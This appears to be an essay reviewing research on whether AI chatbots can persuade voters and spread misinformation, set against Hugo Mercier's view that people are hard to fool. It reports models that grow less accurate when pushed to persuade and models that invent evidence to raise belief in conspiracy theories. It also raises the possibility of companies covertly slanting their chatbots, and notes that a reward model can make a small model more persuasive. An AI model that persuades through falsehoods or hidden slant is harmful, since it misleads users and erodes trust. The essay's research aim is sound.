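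An average also obscures the small group of people who consume most of the misinformation. If half of what someone reads is already false, the required ratio is 1, so any advantage that AI gives to misinformation makes matters worse. The calculation also covers only published news, not what chatbots tell people in private.

### Four ways AI might mislead a population

Wiblin asked Mercier about four ways AI might mislead a whole population. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason to worry about any of them. He added that he knew about misinformation but not much about language models, so he might be underestimating something.

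Mercier argues that having AI write thousands of articles in favour of one conclusion would do little for a propagandist, because there is already more on any subject than anyone will ever read. Hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, he says, but getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it costs a lot, because perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will finish it. He accepts that cheap writing may help propagandists slightly more than respectable newspapers, which will not let ChatGPT write their articles. Propagandists could spend the savings on distribution, but he expects the difference to be very small.

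Mercier also doubts that AI will persuade many people by writing better than any human advocate. He thinks experienced journalists already write so much better than untrained people that even the best possible model would be only slightly better. If AI did make writing more engaging, he argues, honest outlets would benefit too. And if it wrote the most persuasive book ever, he says "five people" would read it, and they would probably have strong views already. His point about journalists may hold for prose, but it is a poor guide to conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than world-championship debaters.

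Mercier expects that if AI adds anything to persuasion, it will be by tailoring arguments to individuals. He says the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, because he could answer objections that his books leave out. But Mercier doubts that people have time for such arguments. He also thinks that people like news and ideas they can share, and that an argument that appeals to only one person will not spread to that person's friends. He says canvassing persuades people too, but he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it on a large scale.

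Canvassing is hard to expand because every conversation takes up a canvasser's time, but chatbots remove that obstacle. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaign bots already hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Mercier's objection to tailored persuasion now depends almost entirely on voters' limited time and attention.

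Wiblin was most worried about noise. If AI fills the internet with fake studies, videos and accounts, people may give up on working out what is true. Mercier replies that when a story is broadly plausible, people judge it by "who is vouching for it". Forgers could doctor photographs long before AI, but readers still believe a photograph in *The New York Times*, because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if it printed a fake. He thinks noise works as a political weapon only where people trust hardly anyone to begin with. Noise could also do damage if it made journalists' work so difficult that good newspapers became unreliable, but he points out that AI helps journalists too.

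Wiblin suggested that if no trustworthy sources were left, the result would be "mass indifference and mass stubbornness", with people keeping the opinions they had. Mercier agreed, and his theory implies the same, since people reject surprising claims by default when they can't check them. He doubts that things will get that bad, because as long as some people want the truth and the government does not interfere, somebody will find it worthwhile to supply it. Stubbornness would still do harm, because people who ignore everything to avoid being fooled by fakes will also ignore a true warning about an epidemic.

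Wiblin was less confident about children who grow up surrounded by AI-generated material and have no earlier picture of the world to rely on. Mercier said he did not know, but he and Wiblin had grown up with fake photographs and still trusted real ones. The surveys of Germans who went to school under the Nazis suggest that Wiblin's concern was reasonable.

### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

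Later elections give some indication of whether the attention limit holds. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms.

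The most alarming case came from Slovakia, where a fake recording that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. His pro-Russian rival won, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia, both already widespread, explain the recording's popularity and the election result.

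These counts include only detected fakes and leave out ordinary persuasive text that AI helped write. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones. They also note that few campaigns used AI for persuasion in 2024, which helps explain why AI had little effect but also means the year was not much of a test. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe for stability.

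American campaigns used AI more in the 2026 midterm elections, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that it had worked. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had won many late votes, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a gain of half a point. The dearth of evidence that advertisements worked is also little guide to how well chatbots can persuade people in conversation.

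Chatbots that text voters are a better test. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. Mercier would expect the low response. But an hour is far longer than the canvassers in Miami needed to change minds, although an hour of texting may contain only a few messages.

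Foreign governments have not done much better. Tadepalli points out that when OpenAI first reported on covert influence operations that used its models, it rated none of the five above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an established view is harder still. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he was more worried that governments, parties and news organisations would use AI carelessly and lose the public's trust. That loss of trust would also matter for Mercier's argument, which relies on trusted institutions to protect people from noise.

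Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. He adds that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking. AI may therefore have had modest effects on elections that nobody has detected.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message. Only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote two or more, the least that would resemble a conversation. This second figure became better known in August 2026, when *Science* used it in a feature on AI persuasion.

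The same researchers nonetheless estimated that chatbots might persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements do. In their survey experiment, a chatbot argued that unauthorised immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support for this was about five percentage points higher a month later. If conversations work equally well outside a survey, a campaign needs 20 of them to persuade one person. The researchers compared three ways of getting conversations with an advertisement that YouTube viewers cannot skip:

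| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a $1 offer on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

In the published version of the paper, according to Simon, the range for chatbots is $48 to $75.

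The comparison depends heavily on the assumed effect of the advertisement. In the survey experiment, a video of a teacher persuaded people about as well as the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would remain when people saw an advertisement on YouTube, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of persuading someone by advertisement from $100 to about $7. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they noticed that survey participants engaged with it more than people who came to it from Meta. Their figures therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper. However, the chatbot ran on a model from 2024, and a more persuasive one would lower the cost.

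They also doubted that a campaign could find enough people to talk to. The survey panel has about 110,000 active members in the United States, so recruiting all of them would persuade 5,500 people. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade some 57,000 people. That is a tiny share of the electorate, but about a fifteenth of Americans live in Florida, whose share would be about 3,800 people, seven times the margin by which Bush won the state in 2000. Treating these as votes would require a further assumption, since the experiment measured opinions about tuition fees.

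### People who start the conversation themselves

All these methods interrupt people who are doing something else, but many people now go to chatbots by choice. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions use them to find election information. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five of its rivals together had about 121 million daily users in March 2025. Simon and Altay mention surveys in which a growing number of people say they have used AI for companionship or emotional support.

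The difficulty of getting people's attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign that wants strangers to talk to its chatbot, but much less of one for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. Mercier did not discuss the company's case in the interview, because in all four of Wiblin's scenarios someone produces material and then has to find an audience for it. But most of what people ask chatbots about has nothing to do with politics. Simon and Altay cite a large international survey from 2025 in which only 7 per cent of people said they used generative AI to get news.

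The surveys on companionship make part of the 2023 footnote look less speculative, although Simon and Altay caution that using a chatbot for company does not prove that someone relies on it. The footnote was also about chatbots that pretend to be human and then spread misinformation, whereas the research Simon and Altay cite describes people who form relationships with chatbots they know are artificial.

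Simon and Altay doubt that even close relationships with chatbots would change people's politics much. They argue that long-term couples have some of the closest relationships, yet there is little evidence that partners change each other's politics. But couples tend to agree about politics from the start, so they have little to change, and few people try to change a partner's mind on an issue like immigration. Simon and Altay cannot rule out that an AI company would use its own chatbot to influence users, for political reasons or to please a government. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, and a public backlash to follow.

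Mercier's own theory gives some reason to think that regular users will listen to chatbots. People trust sources that have been right before, and someone who has had good advice from a chatbot fifty times has grounds for thinking it competent. That person will find it much harder to judge the incentives of the company behind it. Plausibility checking would still protect users on subjects where they have firm beliefs, but it would protect them little on subjects they know nothing about, which are often the ones they ask about.

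## The opposing case: AI can change minds in conversation

Researchers who worry about AI persuasion agree with Mercier that conversation can change minds. They argue that a chatbot can answer one person's objections as they come up while doing the same for a million others.

### Chatbots from Mercier's own laboratory

Mercier helped to test this idea before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 he, Sacha Altay and two colleagues published a study of a chatbot that answered 51 common questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Users picked a question from a menu and read a prepared answer that vaccine specialists had approved. According to *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from the French national research organisation CNRS, 338 people used it for a few minutes while 305 others read a short paragraph about the vaccines. The number of users with positive views rose by 37 per cent,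 and the number refusing vaccination fell by 20 per cent, from 36 per cent of users to 29. The control group hardly changed.

The chatbot's users also read much more than the control group, which might explain the result. In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, Brand and Stafford (2022) gave nearly the same material to 716 British adults who were neutral about the vaccines or against them. Some chose which questions to see answered, and the rest got a random selection. Refusals fell from 53 to 44 per cent overall, and choosing the questions made no difference.

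Mercier's group got a similar result with genetically modified food. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) found that rebuttals of common objections improved attitudes much more than a statement that scientists consider the food safe. A plain list of the rebuttals worked as well as a chatbot that let people pick among them, and the people most hostile at the start changed most. This fits Mercier's theory, because good arguments persuaded people without help from an interactive format. It also suggests that a machine needs no special rapport with its users if it has enough good answers, and language models can offer an answer to almost any objection.

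### Facts, and how many of them

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of persuasion by language models so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the strongest models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A 200-word message written by one of them, GPT-4.5, moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. A conversation usually contains far more than 200 words, so the amount of information may again explain part of that gap.

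The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that imitated the canvassers' method of sharing experiences did worse than models given no strategy. For human canvassers, sharing experiences worked better than presenting facts. It is odd that voters would accept facts from a chatbot if they distrust them from a stranger at the door.

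Giving models a participant's starting opinion, and in some cases age, politics and other details, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive. Mercier had expected any advantage of AI to come from tailoring. He was partly right, in that a chatbot always responds to what the other person has just said, but personal information about the user adds almost nothing.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checks found 81 per cent of all claims accurate, but the figure for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause, because when the researchers told one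 model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. Presumably, a model that has to produce twenty-odd facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

People can also build a persuasive AI without a large company's best model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade most, and used it to choose replies for a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

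Voters' opinions of candidates should be harder to change than their opinions on, say, housing policy, because voters know more about candidates and have a party to follow. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the chatbots moved American voters by up to nearly four points in about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, they moved opponents of the candidate they argued for by about ten points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The American effect is small, but larger than that of the advertisements Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016, which moved opinions of a candidate by the equivalent of little more than one point on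 the same scale.

Lisa Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, points out that when the chatbots argued for a candidate, they improved opinions only among people who had opposed that candidate. They were also more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed personality. Argyle concluded that AI was a very good persuader on the average political issue but "likely not superhuman".

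### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which neither of these studies did. Its four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

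| Persuader | Persuasion effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not clearly more persuasive than before. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The experiment kept people from pasting in prepared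 text, so a campaign with a good file of answers might do better than these debaters.

People can report a new opinion in a survey without giving anything up, and Mercier's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs is a reason to ask whether they act on it. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work, and the sums were tiny. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could also get people to sign petitions. But the fact-filled conversations that are best at changing opinions were less effective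 at producing political action, so a ten-point shift in opinion is weak evidence of what people will do.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had gone too. By comparison, the Miami canvassers' ten-point effect remained after three months, though that was one experiment on one topic.

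Mercier can accept nearly all of this. In his theory, people change their minds when they get good reasons, and someone who hears 37 relevant claims and can answer few of them has some reason to change their mind. The debaters tied with a slower AI, which supports him because it suggests that the AI persuades by making more claims rather than by using a secret technique. But his reply holds only if the reasons are good, or if listeners at least notice when they are not.

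### Does vigilance favour the truth?

In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had similar effects. People who heard the case for a conspiracy thought the AI's arguments were stronger, learned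 more that was new to them and had a larger rise in trust in AI than people who heard the case against.

On average, then, the truth was no more persuasive than falsehood. But the truth produced more large shifts, with 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. After the AI told misled participants what it had got wrong, their belief fell to about six points below its starting level. But the AI corrected each false claim in turn, straight after the lie, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

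People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points with three of the four models, and none of these rises was statistically clear. The share fell with the fourth model, which mostly refused to make the case. Mercier would recognise this pattern, in which people become more inclined to believe something but aren't ready to risk their reputation on it.

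Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points and left its case against conspiracies about as effective as before. The rise shrank partly because the model then refused to argue for the conspiracy in about 15 per cent of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, its effect was still about a third smaller. But in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy still rose by more than 11 points. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said in a press release carried by AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

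Newer models from different companies had very different effects. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

Mercier's best reply is that the participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so the AI's claims did not clash with anything they firmly believed, and they had no time to look anything up. His theory predicts that people will accept a plausible falsehood from a source that seems to know the subject and has no obvious reason to lie. This is a fair defence, but it makes his theory less comforting, because most people are unsure about many things, and vigilance seems to help them with those mainly when somebody else has checked the facts.

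### Do people lower their guard with machines?

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Andrew Maynard (2026), who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, starts from the theory of vigilance that Sperber, Mercier and their colleagues proposed and argues that chatbots get past this vigilance without deceiving anyone. People who talk fluently about a difficult subject have usually studied it, and people who take trouble over someone else's problem usually care. These signs are informative because they take effort, rather like the gazelle's leap. A language model can produce them with almost no effort. It also has no visible stake in the answer, so listeners don't get the cue that makes them wary of a salesman. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals", because the fluency and helpfulness are real but no longer indicate knowledge or goodwill.

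The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Maynard suggests. He writes that the 2025 study in *Science* found AI messages more persuasive than human ones, but it compared AI conversations with AI messages. He also assumes that people accept what they hear unless something triggers doubt, whereas Mercier thinks they reject whatever clashes with their beliefs unless something persuades them. He speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, but Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were slightly harder to persuade.

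Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher, has found that people argue back less against AI than against other people, which would support Maynard. But if they argue back less because AI seems neutral, it should persuade them less when they think it is human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers described the AI as a machine or as a person. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, which reports an experiment with 554 people, concludes that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI. A simpler explanation of Tomaino's result would be that long, instant replies give people little chance to object, although that would apply to any source that could write so fast.

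Warnings give the clearest evidence about motives. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that developers or others can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning cut this by about half. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

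Both sides can claim this result. Mercier can say that people discount a source once they learn that it may have a motive, as his theory says they should, though Maynard can reply that they needed to be told. Knowing also doesn't stop the persuasion altogether. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the voters in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still swayed them. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether a warning makes people ignore a chatbot that is right, which is especially important for Mercier because he thinks people already trust too little.

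### Trust that builds up over months

In all these experiments people talked to a stranger, usually only once on each subject. Mercier thinks people are persuaded mostly by those they know and trust, so a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have far more influence than one they have used for nine minutes. It might also have less, if the user has had time to learn what mistakes it makes. Nobody seems to have settled this by following people for many months as they used a chatbot that sometimes tried to change their minds.

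The indirect evidence is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that people who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade, in either direction, but that frequent users were harder to persuade. If regular use simply built trust and trust built influence, frequent users should have been easier to persuade. These are only correlations, and someone who uses a chatbot every day to write code has a different relationship with it from someone who tells it about a divorce. However, a single conversation raised participants' trust in AI, even when the AI had just misled them.

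Repetition could matter even without any growth in trust. In the 2025 study, around 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. Suppose that someone talks politics with a chatbot once a month, that each conversation moves them by 10 points and that 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift would be 10 points after the first conversation and 14 after the second, and it would level off at about 17:

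10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7

This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the model used its best facts early. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

Mercier could answer that a company, like a friend, has a reason to be honest, since it would lose customers if it used its chatbot for propaganda. That reason holds only if customers would find out. People usually discover that a friend's advice was bad when they act on it, but a slanted account of immigration or a foreign war may never harm users in a way they could trace back to the chatbot.
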